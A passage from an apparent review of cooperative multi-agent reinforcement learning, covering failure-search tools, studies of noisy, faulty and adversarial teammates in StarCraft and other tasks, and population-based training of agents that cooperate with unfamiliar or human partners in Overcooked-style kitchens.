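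Because DisQ checks only the first state, it misses disagreements that develop during play. Of 291 failures in decentralised two-agent Simple Spread, 22% had a disagreement at the start, 60% developed one later and 18% never had one. Gross and colleagues suggest monitoring disagreement throughout the episode. But 38% of successful episodes also had a disagreement at some point, so only about one alarm in eight would occur in an episode that failed. For centralised agents, the alarm would be useless because disagreements were about equally common in failures and successes.

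### Does a gap mean poor coordination?

A low reward doesn't show that poor coordination was the cause, as Gross and colleagues acknowledge, because one agent may have played badly. They therefore looked for more direct signs, such as collisions. In Simple Spread, agents with decentralised training collided in 48% of the failures and 22% of the other episodes. With centralised training the difference was smaller, 22% against 16%.

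The results in Speaker Listener, where DisQ helped most, may have little to do with coordination. The listener ended up nearest a wrong landmark in 99% of the failures and 64% of the other episodes, or about 66% of all episodes. The standard version of this game has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored the speaker would end up nearest a wrong one about 67% of the time. These agents seem never to have learned to communicate. The speaker in the standard game also sees only which landmark is the goal, so its Q-value estimate can hardly change between starting states. A large gap between the two agents' estimates then mostly means that the listener's is unusual, perhaps because the landmarks are far away. Selecting the starting states with the lowest average Q-value might work just as well, but Gross and colleagues compared DisQ only with random and genetic search.

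Agents can also assign the same value to a state and still fail together. In the lever game, self-play agents from different training runs would all estimate a reward of 1.0, so their estimates would not differ, yet most pairs would earn nothing. DisQ may help find weaknesses in a team that trained together, but it is a poor test for incompatible conventions.

It is also hard to use on most of the kitchen agents, because they are trained with PPO, which produces action probabilities but no Q-values. Some related methods do estimate the value of a state, but they use one network for the whole team, so teammates have no separate estimates that could disagree. It also requires access to each agent's internals, so it cannot be used with people or other developers' agents.

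### Finding different kinds of failure

A search that only minimises reward may find the same failure repeatedly. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing multi-agent system testing with diversity-guided exploration and adaptive critical state exploitation*, address this with a tool, MASTest. It runs episodes, compares how individual agents and the whole team behaved, and favours tests that differ from earlier ones. It also changes an agent's action at critical moments to provoke failures. In a navigation task and *StarCraft II*, MASTest found 50% to 500% more failure patterns than the methods it was compared with.

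MASTest must run an episode before it can judge how different the behaviour was, while DisQ decides beforehand. DisQ also does not interfere with the agents, so any failure comes from the team's own behaviour. A failure in MASTest may instead show that the team could not recover from a mistake that the tester forced on it.

What a search finds also depends on the definition of failure. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, look for episodes in which the agents' individual rewards are very unequal. They use Jain's fairness index, which for $N$ agents with rewards $x_i$ is

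$$\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{N\sum_i x_i^2}$$

The index is 1 if all $N$ agents earn the same reward and $1/N$ if one agent earns all of it. A test based on the team's total reward would miss a robot that stands idle while the rest of the fleet completes every job. FairTest found far more unfair episodes than MASTest did, but MASTest wasn't designed to search for them, so the comparison doesn't show which is better at finding other failures.

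### Kitchens that expose a weakness

A tester can search over floor plans as well as starting positions. Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021) generated new Overcooked layouts in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*. A neural network trained on kitchens designed by people turns a list of numbers into a floor plan. Many of these plans are unusable, for example because a chef can't reach the pot, so a second program makes the smallest set of changes that lets both chefs reach everything they need. The search varies the numbers and simulates a game in each resulting kitchen.

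To get a varied collection, the search sorts the kitchens by how the team behaves in them, such as how many more onions the robot handles than the human. For each type, it keeps the kitchen that best meets the search's goal, which can be a high team score or, in a search for failures, a low one. It concentrates on types it has rarely found.

Searching only for low scores would mostly find kitchens where everything is far apart. Fontaine and colleagues therefore ran each game twice, once with the robot being tested, which has to guess what the human is about to do, and once with a robot that already knows. They searched for the largest difference between the two scores, which removes most of the effect of the kitchen's own difficulty.

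In one of the resulting kitchens, the simulated human picks up an onion just as the robot fills the last free pot. With nowhere to put the onion, the human waits at the pot and blocks the robot. This failure comes from an oversight in the human model. In another kitchen, the two get stuck in a narrow corridor, and a rule for breaking deadlocks makes the human take a random step backwards. The robot wrongly infers from this step that the human wants an onion, and does not make way. Here the fault lies in how the robot infers intentions. Neither chef was a trained neural network, but the same search could test one.

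Such precisely timed failures may not recur if behaviour changes slightly. When the simulated human made 10% of its moves at random, the kitchens from the failure search still tended to produce a similar division of work, but less reliably. For the difference in soups delivered, the rank correlation with the original results fell from 0.76 to 0.50. In a study with 27 people, kitchens chosen for smooth teamwork in simulation let both partners stay active for more of the time. The predicted differences in how long the chefs got stuck didn't appear, because people quickly stepped aside.

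### How reliable the tools are

The best independent evidence comes from tests of single agents. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing. A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs, often slightly changed versions of earlier ones, to find ones that make it fail. Each tool had 12 hours to find crashes in a simple car task, a two-legged walking robot and a driving simulator.

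Random testing came second in the first two tasks. For the walking robot, it found 8,026 crashes, more than four of the five fuzzers did, because it needed no time to select tests. In the driving simulator, where each test takes much longer, three fuzzers did better. MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three tasks, but its driving crashes fell into only two groups of similar behaviour, compared with about six for random testing. The tools also found crashes from almost entirely different starting points, so a search that finds no crashes is only weak evidence that none exist.

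Kang, You and colleagues counted a crash only if another, very reliable agent could complete the same test, which excludes impossible situations. A similar check would work for teams. If a separately trained team succeeds from the same starting state, the first team's failure was avoidable. Kang, You and colleagues left MASTest out of their comparison because it relies on measures of team diversity.

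*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems with how researchers evaluate such tools. First, some tools learn to predict failures from an agent's training records, but the finished agent may no longer fail in the same situations. When Xu and colleagues repeated 4,547 recorded parking tests with the finished agent, the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. Second, searches that start from recorded failures can find the same failures again and count them as discoveries.

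Training an agent on the failures that a search has found can make it worse. Kang, You and colleagues retrained the walking robot on crashes found by the fuzzer CureFuzz. Random testing then found 6,502 crashes, up from 4,399. CureFuzz found 804 both times, so a developer who tested the robot only with CureFuzz would not have noticed that it had got worse.

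## Measuring the effect of noise, faulty teammates and attacks

Some experiments interfere with the team itself, unlike searches through starting states. They give an agent false observations, replace its actions or switch it off, and then measure how much the team can still achieve.

### How one agent's failure spreads

*Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tests two agents on a ten-by-ten grid with two buttons. The team has 20 steps to press both, and each agent sees only its own position. After ordinary training with QMIX, a form of Q-learning for teams, each agent walks to the nearer button and the team succeeds. When Zhao and colleagues made one agent stand still for the whole game, the other pressed its own button and wandered until time ran out. It had enough time to press both, since an agent trained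 with occasional crashes did so. But the ordinarily trained agent had never needed to press the second button, and it couldn't see that its partner was stuck.

A faulty agent can also disrupt teammates that do see it. In one StarCraft battle, Zhao and colleagues made a soldier act at random, and another soldier with an intact policy also stopped acting sensibly.

When an agent fails, the loss of its work is only part of the damage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) compares two policies for drones that collect data, one trained only in teams of five and the other in teams of various sizes. Neither policy experienced a failure in training. In the test, both started with five drones, some of which shut down permanently during the flight. As shutdowns became more likely, the success rate fell sharply for the policy trained in teams of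 five but stayed high for the other. Both policies faced the same failure rates, so the missing drones alone can't explain the difference.

When a failure spreads, the agent that shows trouble first may not be the one that caused it. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, trace failures back to their source with the help of critics, networks that estimate future reward during training. Let $L_i$ be the negative of agent $i$'s estimated reward, so a higher value is worse. If agent $j$ changes its action by $\delta$, the cost to agent $i$ changes by approximately

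$$\Delta L_i\approx g^\top\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\delta$$

where $g$ and $H$ are the first and second derivatives of $L_i$ with respect to $j$'s action. Suppose the action is a single number, with $g=2$ and $H=6$. A deviation of 0.1 then costs 0.23, and one five times as large costs 1.75, almost eight times as much. In such a state, a modest error by one agent can cause a dramatic failure in another. Shefin and colleagues identified the true source in 88.2% to 99.4% of cases in a navigation task and StarCraft, but they assumed that each episode has only one.

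### Noise, faults and steering

Experiments of this kind use three sorts of disturbance, which differ in how the disturbed behaviour relates to the team's goal:

- Random noise alters observations or actions without regard to the consequences.
- A faulty teammate stops following the policy it learned, which is how *Fault Tolerant Multi-Agent Learning with Adversarial Budget Constraints* (2025) describes a malfunction. It may stand still or move at random.
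- A steered teammate does whatever lowers the team's reward, because somebody controls its actions or feeds it misleading observations.

When the disturbance affects actions, all three fit the mixture that Li and colleagues use for a faulty actor, in which the disturbing policy $\hat{\pi}^i$ has weight $\epsilon$ and agent $i$'s trained policy $\pi^i$ has weight $1-\epsilon$:

$$\tilde{\pi}^i=\epsilon\,\hat{\pi}^i+(1-\epsilon)\,\pi^i$$

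Suppose a chef's trained policy chooses "interact" with probability 0.9, and the disturbing policy $\hat{\pi}^i$ picks one of the six actions at random. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the chef interacts with probability $0.2\times\tfrac16+0.8\times0.9\approx0.75$. If $\hat{\pi}^i$ instead chooses the most harmful action, the same formula describes a steered agent. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) used this worst-case version for single agents in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*.

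The formula applies separately at every timestep, so it models scattered errors much better than lasting faults. In a kitchen game of 400 timesteps, $\epsilon=0.2$ gives about 80 disturbed actions, but the chance that any particular ten in a row are all disturbed is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million. Zhao and colleagues instead decide at the start of each game whether an agent has crashed for the whole game. A crash probability of 0.1 gives the same average share of disturbed actions as $\epsilon=0.1$, but a team of eight then has at least one crashed member in 57% of its games, whereas with $\epsilon=0.1$ every agent makes occasional mistakes in every game.

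### One corrupted player in StarCraft

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made an early attempt to measure how much damage one corrupted agent can do. Their team of five QMIX agents fought an equal team controlled by the computer. When they altered only one agent's observations, the win rate fell from 98.9% to 0% and the average reward from 20 to 9.4. The reward fell only by about half because a losing team still gets some reward for damaging its opponents.

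The changes to the observations were modest. An observation has 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the changes added up to 8.3 on average. They did almost exactly as much harm as controlling the player directly, which Lin and colleagues also tried, over 500 games for each kind of behaviour:

| What one player does | Average reward | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its trained policy | 20.0 | 99.8% |
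| Acts at random | 11.1 | 3.4% |
| Takes the action it rates lowest | 10.5 | 1.0% |
| Follows a policy trained to lower the team's reward | 9.4 | 0% |

(The paper gives the undisturbed win rate as 98.9% in one place and 99.8% in another.)

A player that acts at random causes 84% of the lost reward and nearly all the lost games. Deliberate steering adds little, at least by these measures, because a win rate of 3.4% can hardly fall further. Ordinary faults are therefore as much a concern as attacks.

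It's less clear how much of the damage comes from the other four teammates playing badly. The sides were evenly matched, so four good players might lose to five opponents even if they kept playing perfectly. Lin and colleagues didn't test the team with one player missing.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) come closer to such a test in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They note that ten trained marines beat eleven computer-controlled ones almost every time. They then trained teams of eleven and replaced one marine with a "traitor" trained to make its team lose. These teams won at most 6% of their games, even though they still had ten loyal marines. A traitor therefore seems to do more harm than a missing player. But the first ten marines had trained as a team of ten, while the loyal marines had always had an eleventh teammate,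 so removing that teammate might also have confused them.

Guo and colleagues tested two training methods, QMIX and MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. Besides the traitor, they tried small harmful changes to observations. In a third test, they corrupted the training by reversing the sign of the highest 10% of rewards in each episode. The table shows the percentage of games won, with 32 games per test:

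| Battle | Method | Undisturbed | Changed observations | Corrupted training rewards | One traitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five against five | QMIX | 97% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| | MAPPO | 100% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Eleven against eleven | QMIX | 100% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| | MAPPO | 100% | 31% | 0% | 0% |

Unlike the other two tests, the reward test disrupts the agents' training and leaves the final games undisturbed. The largest rewards are for damaging and killing enemies, so reversing these rewards taught the agents to run away, and some games ran out of time.

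MAPPO performed better than QMIX with changed observations in both battles, and the differences are large enough to take seriously even with 32 games. QMIX's apparent advantage against a traitor rests on two wins. Guo and colleagues didn't test random changes of the same size, so their observation test can't separate sensitivity to noise from sensitivity to carefully chosen changes.

### Attackers who know less

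Lin and colleagues assumed an attacker with access to the corrupted agent's network, which an outsider would seldom have. In *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) asked whether teams are still vulnerable when the attacker knows much less. One of their attackers can see and alter the agents' observations but knows nothing about their actions, rewards or networks. The other can't even see the observations it alters. Both try to make teammates' observations disagree. In StarCraft, for example, agents do best when they all attack the weakest enemy, which they can't do if each sees a different enemy as the weakest.

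Andam and colleagues tested 22 tasks in which agents gather food, move shelves in a warehouse or fight in StarCraft. The attacker that could see observations did substantial harm in many of the tasks. In two StarCraft battles, it did nearly as much harm as an attacker with full access to the agents' networks. Food-gathering teams suffered most when all the agents had to collect each item together.

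The attacker that saw nothing was also effective in many food-gathering and warehouse tasks, but in three of the six StarCraft battles it did little more harm than random noise. The comparison was demanding because Andam and colleagues tried several types of noise and used the most harmful one at each strength.

These results confirm that changing agents' observations can harm a team even if the attacker knows little. They give weaker support to the claim that corrupting a single agent is enough, because the attack remained strong when it affected at least half the agents, whereas Lin and colleagues needed only one in five.

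The size of the disturbance also matters. In the food-gathering tasks, the smallest disturbance made episodes anywhere from 6% shorter to 34% longer, while the largest made them up to 286% longer. A team slowed that much still finishes its job, but it takes nearly four times as long as usual, which would be expensive in a warehouse.

### A larger comparison

Most of these studies cover a few tasks and disturbances. Li and colleagues compared many more, using three training methods. MAPPO and HAPPO are versions of PPO for teams, and HAPPO is designed for agents with different roles. MADDPG is an older method that adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training.

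The 18 tasks come from four simulators. Six involve a pair of robot hands, six involve drones, three involve traffic and three involve the voltage in a power grid. For each task, Li and colleagues trained teams with default settings and then changed one of 15 hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) at a time. This gave 34 configurations, each trained with five random seeds.

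They then applied 13 disturbances to the finished teams:

- Six affect observations. The changes are random, chosen to do harm at the current moment, or produced by a policy trained to do lasting harm. Each type applies either to all agents at strength 0.1 or to one agent at strength 0.2.
- Six affect actions in the same combinations, with $\epsilon=0.1$ for all agents or 0.2 for one. The paper's appendix gives an exception, in which the trained harmful policy replaces a single agent completely.
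- One affects the environment, for example by changing the obstacles or the demand for electricity. Here the score is the worst of 50 random variations.

Each of the 3,060 trained teams has one undisturbed score, 13 scores for robustness and 13 for resilience (how well the team does after the disturbance ends). Counting each score as one "experiment" gives a total of $5\times18\times34\times27=82{,}620$.

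The environment variations include changes to the reward for a drone collision, so an environment score can change even if the drones fly exactly as before.

### When good cooperation helps

Li and colleagues found that teams with high undisturbed scores generally also did well under mild disturbances, but the link weakened as the disturbances did more damage.

The paper reports $r=0.85$ for robustness and $r=0.76$ for resilience, which are easy to misread as the strength of the link itself. For each type of disturbance, Li and colleagues calculated how much performance fell and how strongly the undisturbed scores correlated with the disturbed ones. They then correlated these two quantities with each other. Suppose, for example, that the link between cooperation and robustness is 0.9 when a disturbance costs 10% of the score, 0.6 when it costs 40% and 0.3 when it costs 70%. These three points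 lie exactly on a falling line. The reported 0.85 describes how closely the real points follow such a line, so it measures how regularly the link weakens. (A falling line would normally give a negative $r$, so the study presumably records the damage as a negative change.)

Scores under mild disturbance correlate with ordinary scores partly because a slightly disturbed game is nearly an ordinary game, so a team that is better at the task will usually earn more in both. The correlation may be weaker under severe disturbance because the agents face situations for which ordinary practice may not have prepared them. Every team might also score so badly that the remaining differences are mostly chance.

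The three training methods were about equally robust overall, but MADDPG did better with disturbed actions, while MAPPO and HAPPO did better with disturbed observations. MADDPG's advantage makes sense because its agents were trained with noisy actions. Li and colleagues attribute MAPPO and HAPPO's advantage to their centralised critic, which uses information from the whole team during training. That can't be the whole explanation, since MADDPG's critics also use the whole state and every agent's actions.

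### Why robustness to one disturbance does not carry over

Teams that coped well with one kind of disturbance often did badly with another, perhaps because training with one doesn't necessarily help with the other. If a motor fault moves a drone the wrong way, the drone can observe its new position at the next timestep and correct the error, so its policy must be able to recover from unusual positions. If a sensor gives the wrong position, the drone may steer towards the wrong place, and the next reading may be wrong too, so its policy must not react too strongly to small changes in its input.

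Agents that were robust to small disturbances of the whole team were also not necessarily robust to a large disturbance of one agent. In the button game, agents that occasionally take a wrong step still reach their buttons a little late, but if one agent stops working, the other has to do a job it never learned. Li and colleagues also cite an earlier method whose agents had trained with small disturbances of the whole team and failed when one member was badly disturbed. Their own comparison can't fully separate the effect of how many agents were disturbed from the effect of how strongly, because disturbances of a single agent were also twice as strong.

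The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues calculated correlations between pairs of disturbances and tested whether these were lower for different kinds than for similar ones. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, but the reported test, $F(2,153)=9.53$ for robustness, implies 156 values, so it probably counted every pair twice. Counting them once would roughly halve the statistic. The result for disturbances to observations, actions and the environment would probably remain significant, but the result for disturbances to one agent versus all agents, $F(1,142)=4.36$, probably would not. Lower correlations also don't show that the different kinds are "uncorrelated", as the paper calls them.

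Even so, a developer who has tested a team only with noisy sensors shouldn't assume that the team will cope with a broken motor.

### Which training settings helped

In nine of the 18 tasks, changing a single hyperparameter had a stronger effect than switching between training methods. Li and colleagues examined several common choices:

- **The critic's learning rate.** Results improved when the critic learned faster than the network that chooses actions.
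- **Leaky ReLU.** This activation function passes on a weak signal where the usual ReLU outputs zero. It improved results on average.
- **GAE and PopArt.** Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) estimates how much better an action was than expected, and PopArt rescales the critic's targets. Both are standard in MAPPO, but results improved without them.
- **Parameter sharing.** Using one network for all agents usually made results worse, although it helped in the traffic tasks, where the agents have similar jobs.
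- **Exploration.** Encouraging more varied actions in training helped MAPPO and HAPPO, but had mixed effects on MADDPG.

These are the effects of changing one setting at a time. Li and colleagues also used a regression to find out which individual gains carried over when they combined the best settings for each task. A positive weight means that a setting's own effect tended to carry over:

| Setting | Average effect on its own | Weight in combination |
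|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate for the critic | Better | 0.78 |
| Leaky ReLU | Better | −0.24 |
| GAE switched off | Better | −0.57 |
| PopArt switched off | Better | 2.05 |
| Parameter sharing switched on | Worse | 0.89 |

Both analyses support using a faster critic and removing PopArt. The advice about Leaky ReLU and GAE is more doubtful. Switching off GAE also cut the score in a simulated running task from 19,273 to 6,629, so it would be a bad general rule.

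Li and colleagues also recommend early stopping, which here means keeping the version of a team with the best combined score for cooperation, robustness and resilience instead of the last version. This raised robustness by 13.62% on average, and cooperation and resilience by less than 3%. The combined score could not fall, because the last version is one of the candidates.

With the best settings for each task, cooperation improved by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. The same settings also improved teams trained with ERNIE, a method designed for robustness. These results probably overstate the gains, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same three scores they reported. Testing the settings with new disturbances would show how much of the improvement is real.

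Because the robustness scores are raw returns, they can also rise while a team loses a larger share of its reward. Suppose a team earns 100 points normally and 60 when disturbed. The average gains would raise these scores to about 153 and 81, so the team would keep 53% of its normal score under disturbance instead of 60%. A power company may care only about the higher total, but someone who needs predictable performance may be more concerned about the larger proportional loss.

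### From control tasks to human partners

None of Li and colleagues' tasks involves a person, and the agents in a team have always trained together. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a disturbed agent still follows its familiar policy 80% of the time. A human partner has never followed that policy, so having one corresponds to $\epsilon=1$ with an unknown $\hat{\pi}^i$ in the formula, which is far from most of the conditions in the study.

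People's departures from an agent's expectations also last longer than scattered random actions. Someone may stop to read a message or keep using the same pot for a whole game. Zhao and colleagues' crashed agents represent the person reading a message better than random actions do, and Knott and colleagues' kitchen tests with a motionless partner do so better still. Neither represents a competent person with a different routine. People can also compensate for an agent's faults, as they did in Carroll and colleagues' study when they stepped aside for the self-play agents, but the disturbances described here either ignore the team or work against it.

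The hyperparameter results are the least likely to carry over to the kitchen. Several changed between simulators; parameter sharing, for example, hurt in most of the control tasks but helped in StarCraft. The weakening link between cooperation and robustness seems more relevant. An unfamiliar partner is often a severe disturbance, as the cross-play results in Counter Circuit showed, so a high self-play score may be a poor predictor of how an agent will do with a person. Checking this directly would require testing agents with different self-play scores, each with people whose routines range from familiar to very unusual.

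## Training with a varied population of partners

Training an agent with only one kind of partner doesn't reward it for learning to play with other kinds. The most common remedy is to train it with many different partners, in the hope that a new partner will resemble at least one of them. The main methods differ mostly in where those partners come from.

### The two-stage recipe

In the first stage, the developer builds a population of $K$ partners with policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$. In the second, the partners stop learning and a new agent trains with all of them. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *PopGen*, write the goal of the second stage as

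$$\pi_c^*=\arg\max_{\pi_c}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(\pi_c,\pi_k)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the new agent's policy. The result is a best response to the whole population. If the partners kept learning, they would adapt to the agent, and the group could drift towards a single convention.

The agent is not told which partner it has. Suppose that half the partners in a ring-shaped kitchen walk clockwise and half walk the other way, and that a game scores 200 points if both chefs go the same way and nothing otherwise. An agent that always walks clockwise averages 100 points, while one that watches its partner for a few steps and then follows might earn 190 with every partner. Training therefore favours watching, provided that the agent has a memory. But if every partner walks clockwise, an agent that always does the same earns the full 200, and adding more such partners gives watching no advantage.

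Because an average can hide a failure with one partner, some methods choose difficult partners more often. They rank the partners from 1, for the one with whom the agent scores highest, to $K$, and pick partner $k$ with probability

$$p_k=\frac{\text{rank}_k^{\,\beta}}{\sum_j \text{rank}_j^{\,\beta}}$$

With four partners and $\beta=1$, the agent plays 40% of its games with the most difficult partner and 10% with the easiest.

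### Relabelling the game

Other-play, the method that solved the lever game, creates variety without a separate population. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of renaming things that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, for example, swapping the names of two colours throughout makes no difference to the game. Let $\Phi$ be the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi^2)$ the partner's policy after relabelling. Hu and colleagues replace the self-play objective with

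$$\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where training draws a new $\phi$ at random for each game. Hanabi's five colours can be renamed in 120 ways. If two agents agree that a hint about red means "discard your first card", the agreement breaks down as soon as one of them gets the colours in another order. An agreement that any hint about a card means "play this card" survives, because it doesn't depend on a particular colour.

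Other-play requires the designer to know the symmetries in advance, and it only removes conventions that depend on them. For example, two chefs might each look after one pot, or one might do all the filling and the other all the serving. No relabelling turns one arrangement into the other, so other-play doesn't prepare an agent for both. Gessler and colleagues' other-play agents also did poorly with each other in most of the kitchens where only one chef sees the recipe.

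### Early versions of trained agents

Relabelled partners also all have the same skill, unlike people. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) builds a population that varies in both skill and convention. Its method, fictitious co-play (FCP), trains 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random seeds and keeps three versions of each: the untrained network, a version that earns about half the final reward, and the finished agent. A new agent then trains with all 96. The different seeds can lead to different conventions, and the earlier versions add different levels of skill without extra training.

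To see which kind of variety mattered, Strouse and colleagues left out the earlier versions, and in one variant replaced them with variety in the design of the partners' networks. The table gives the average number of soups in games of 540 timesteps, over five kitchens:

| Test partner | Full method | Finished partners only | Finished partners with varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
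| Other self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The last two rows favour the full method because its training population contains the same kinds of partner. The human proxy is a fairer test, and the earlier versions more than doubled the score on it.

Leaving them out also cuts the population from 96 partners to 32, but the smaller number can't explain the drop. When Strouse and colleagues ran the full method with only four self-play agents, and therefore 12 partners of mixed skill, the new agent still delivered 8.4 soups with the proxy, more than after training with 32 experts. Adding self-play agents helped up to about 32, after which the score hardly changed (10.8 soups with 128).

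They then recruited 114 people online. Each person played 20 one-minute games, four in each kitchen, each with a different agent. After every second game, participants compared their last two partners on a five-point scale. They earned ten cents for every soup.

Teams with the FCP agent delivered more soups than teams with an agent trained with a behavioural clone ($t(1707)=7.8$), an agent from a population that learned together ($t(1707)=8.2$) or a self-play agent ($t(1707)=12.3$), all with $p<0.001$. The FCP agent also did much better than the variant trained without earlier versions of its partners ($t(797)=14.4$, $p<0.001$), so training with partners of mixed skill also helped when the agent played with people. The FCP agent used both pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

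People's preferences were less clear-cut. They preferred the FCP agent to the self-play agent ($p<0.001$), but their preference for it over the clone-trained agent was only just significant ($p=0.047$). The clone was also a weak competitor, having learned from half of five recorded games per kitchen, far fewer than Carroll and colleagues' clones had.

### Rewarding partners for being different

Training agents with different random seeds is an inefficient way to get a varied population, because different seeds often lead to the same convention. Teiletche and colleagues trained self-play agents on a task in which two agents have to meet at one of four equally good landmarks. Populations of four agents covered 2.8 landmarks on average, and in one of five populations all four agents settled on the same landmark. This overlap, which they call a collapse, is about what chance would produce, since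 four random choices would cover 2.7 landmarks on average.

Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) therefore gives partners a bonus for varied behaviour. It trains $K$ partners at the same time and adds the following to the reward at each timestep:

$$\eta\,\mathcal{H}(\bar\pi),\qquad \bar\pi=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the average of the partners' action probabilities, $\mathcal{H}$ is entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and $\eta$ is the weight of the bonus. If one partner always goes left and another always goes right, the average is half left and half right, with an entropy of $\ln 2\approx0.69$. But two identical partners that each choose left or right at random with equal probability have the same average and get the same bonus. MEP can therefore produce partners that behave more randomly without taking on different roles.

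CoMeDi (Cross-play Optimized, Mixed-play Enforced Diversity) looks for incompatible conventions directly. It trains the partners one after another. For each candidate $\pi$, it finds the existing partner $\pi_j$ with which the candidate scores highest, and it then optimises

$$\pi_k=\arg\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi,\pi)-\lambda_X\,J(\pi,\pi_j)+\lambda_M\,J_M(\pi,\pi_j)$$

The first term rewards a candidate for playing well with a copy of itself, and the second penalises it for playing well with an existing partner. With only these two terms, a candidate would also be rewarded for sabotage, because it could stop working whenever its partner seemed unfamiliar.

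The third term, called mixed play, discourages this. A game begins with the candidate and the existing partner. At a random moment, a copy of the candidate replaces the partner, and only the points earned afterwards count. A candidate that freezes in unfamiliar situations does badly here. Teiletche and colleagues use the original weights, $\lambda_X=0.25$ and $\lambda_M=1$. Here is an invented example with these weights:

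| Candidate | With itself | With existing partner | Mixed play | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same convention as the existing partner | 200 | 200 | 100 | 250 |
| Stops working with strangers | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| New convention | 200 | 0 | 90 | 290 |

Mixed play is worth about half a normal game here because, on average, the switch comes halfway through.

### Partners with their own preferences

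The partners described so far all learn to earn points in the game, but a person may care about something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* illustrates this with a kitchen that accepts soups made from three onions or three tomatoes. Tomato soup takes many extra steps, so every agent in an FCP population learned to cook only onion soup. If a person who dislikes onions starts filling a pot with tomatoes, the agent trained with that population keeps fetching onions, adds them to the pot and ruins the soup. Adding more seeds would probably not help, because tomato soup earns a partner fewer points and training therefore discourages cooking it.

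The paper's method, hidden-utility self-play (HSP), gives each partner its own hidden reward. Like the reward for ZSC-Eval's test partners, it adds up randomly weighted events, such as somebody picking up a tomato, but it leaves out the game's reward. The partner maximises this hidden reward while its training teammate maximises the game's reward. A partner with a positive weight for tomatoes and a negative weight for onions would behave much like the person in the example. HSP then drops partners whose event counts are too similar and trains the final agent with the rest on the game's reward.

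The paper proves that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it optimal. This condition is easy to meet, because if the hidden reward is zero everywhere, every way of playing is equally good. In practice, the population can only be as varied as the list of events allows. The result also doesn't cover people who change their behaviour in response to the agent, as most people do.

### Sampling partners from a generative model

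However its members differ, a population is still a fixed list. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, train a model that can produce new partners between and around the ones on the list. They call the method GAMMA (Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation). It works in three steps:

1. Record games between members of a population (100,000 games in their experiments), or use recorded human games.
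2. Train a variational autoencoder on them. An encoder compresses a player's game into a code $z$ of 16 numbers, and a decoder predicts the player's next action from the code and the game so far.
3. Train the agent with PPO. At the start of each game, draw a random code and let the decoder play as the partner.

For a recorded game $\tau$, the autoencoder maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid\tau)}\left[\sum_t\log p(a_t\mid z,\tau_{<t})\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

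where $q$ is the encoder, $p$ the decoder and $\tau_{<t}$ the game before action $a_t$. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random draw is likely to produce a sensible player. Without it, the codes of real games could be scattered, with large gaps in which the decoder had never learned anything.

Another version uses a small amount of human data to produce more human-like partners. It encodes recorded human games, averages the codes and draws new codes from around that average. Liang and colleagues also adjust the decoder with the human games. In an early trial, they adjusted the encoder too. In a kitchen with only 11 human games, the resulting agent scored 34, compared with 104 when they adjusted only the decoder.

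For the main trial, they recruited 80 people online and tested nine agents in random order, in 60-second games. They used Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter, a more complex version where the chefs can make onion or tomato soup. The table gives the average team scores. "Direct" means that the agent trained with the population itself or, for human recordings, with a behavioural clone.

| Source of partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter, direct | Multi-strategy Counter, GAMMA |
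|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi population | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP population | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| MEP population and human recordings | – | 91 | – | 93 |

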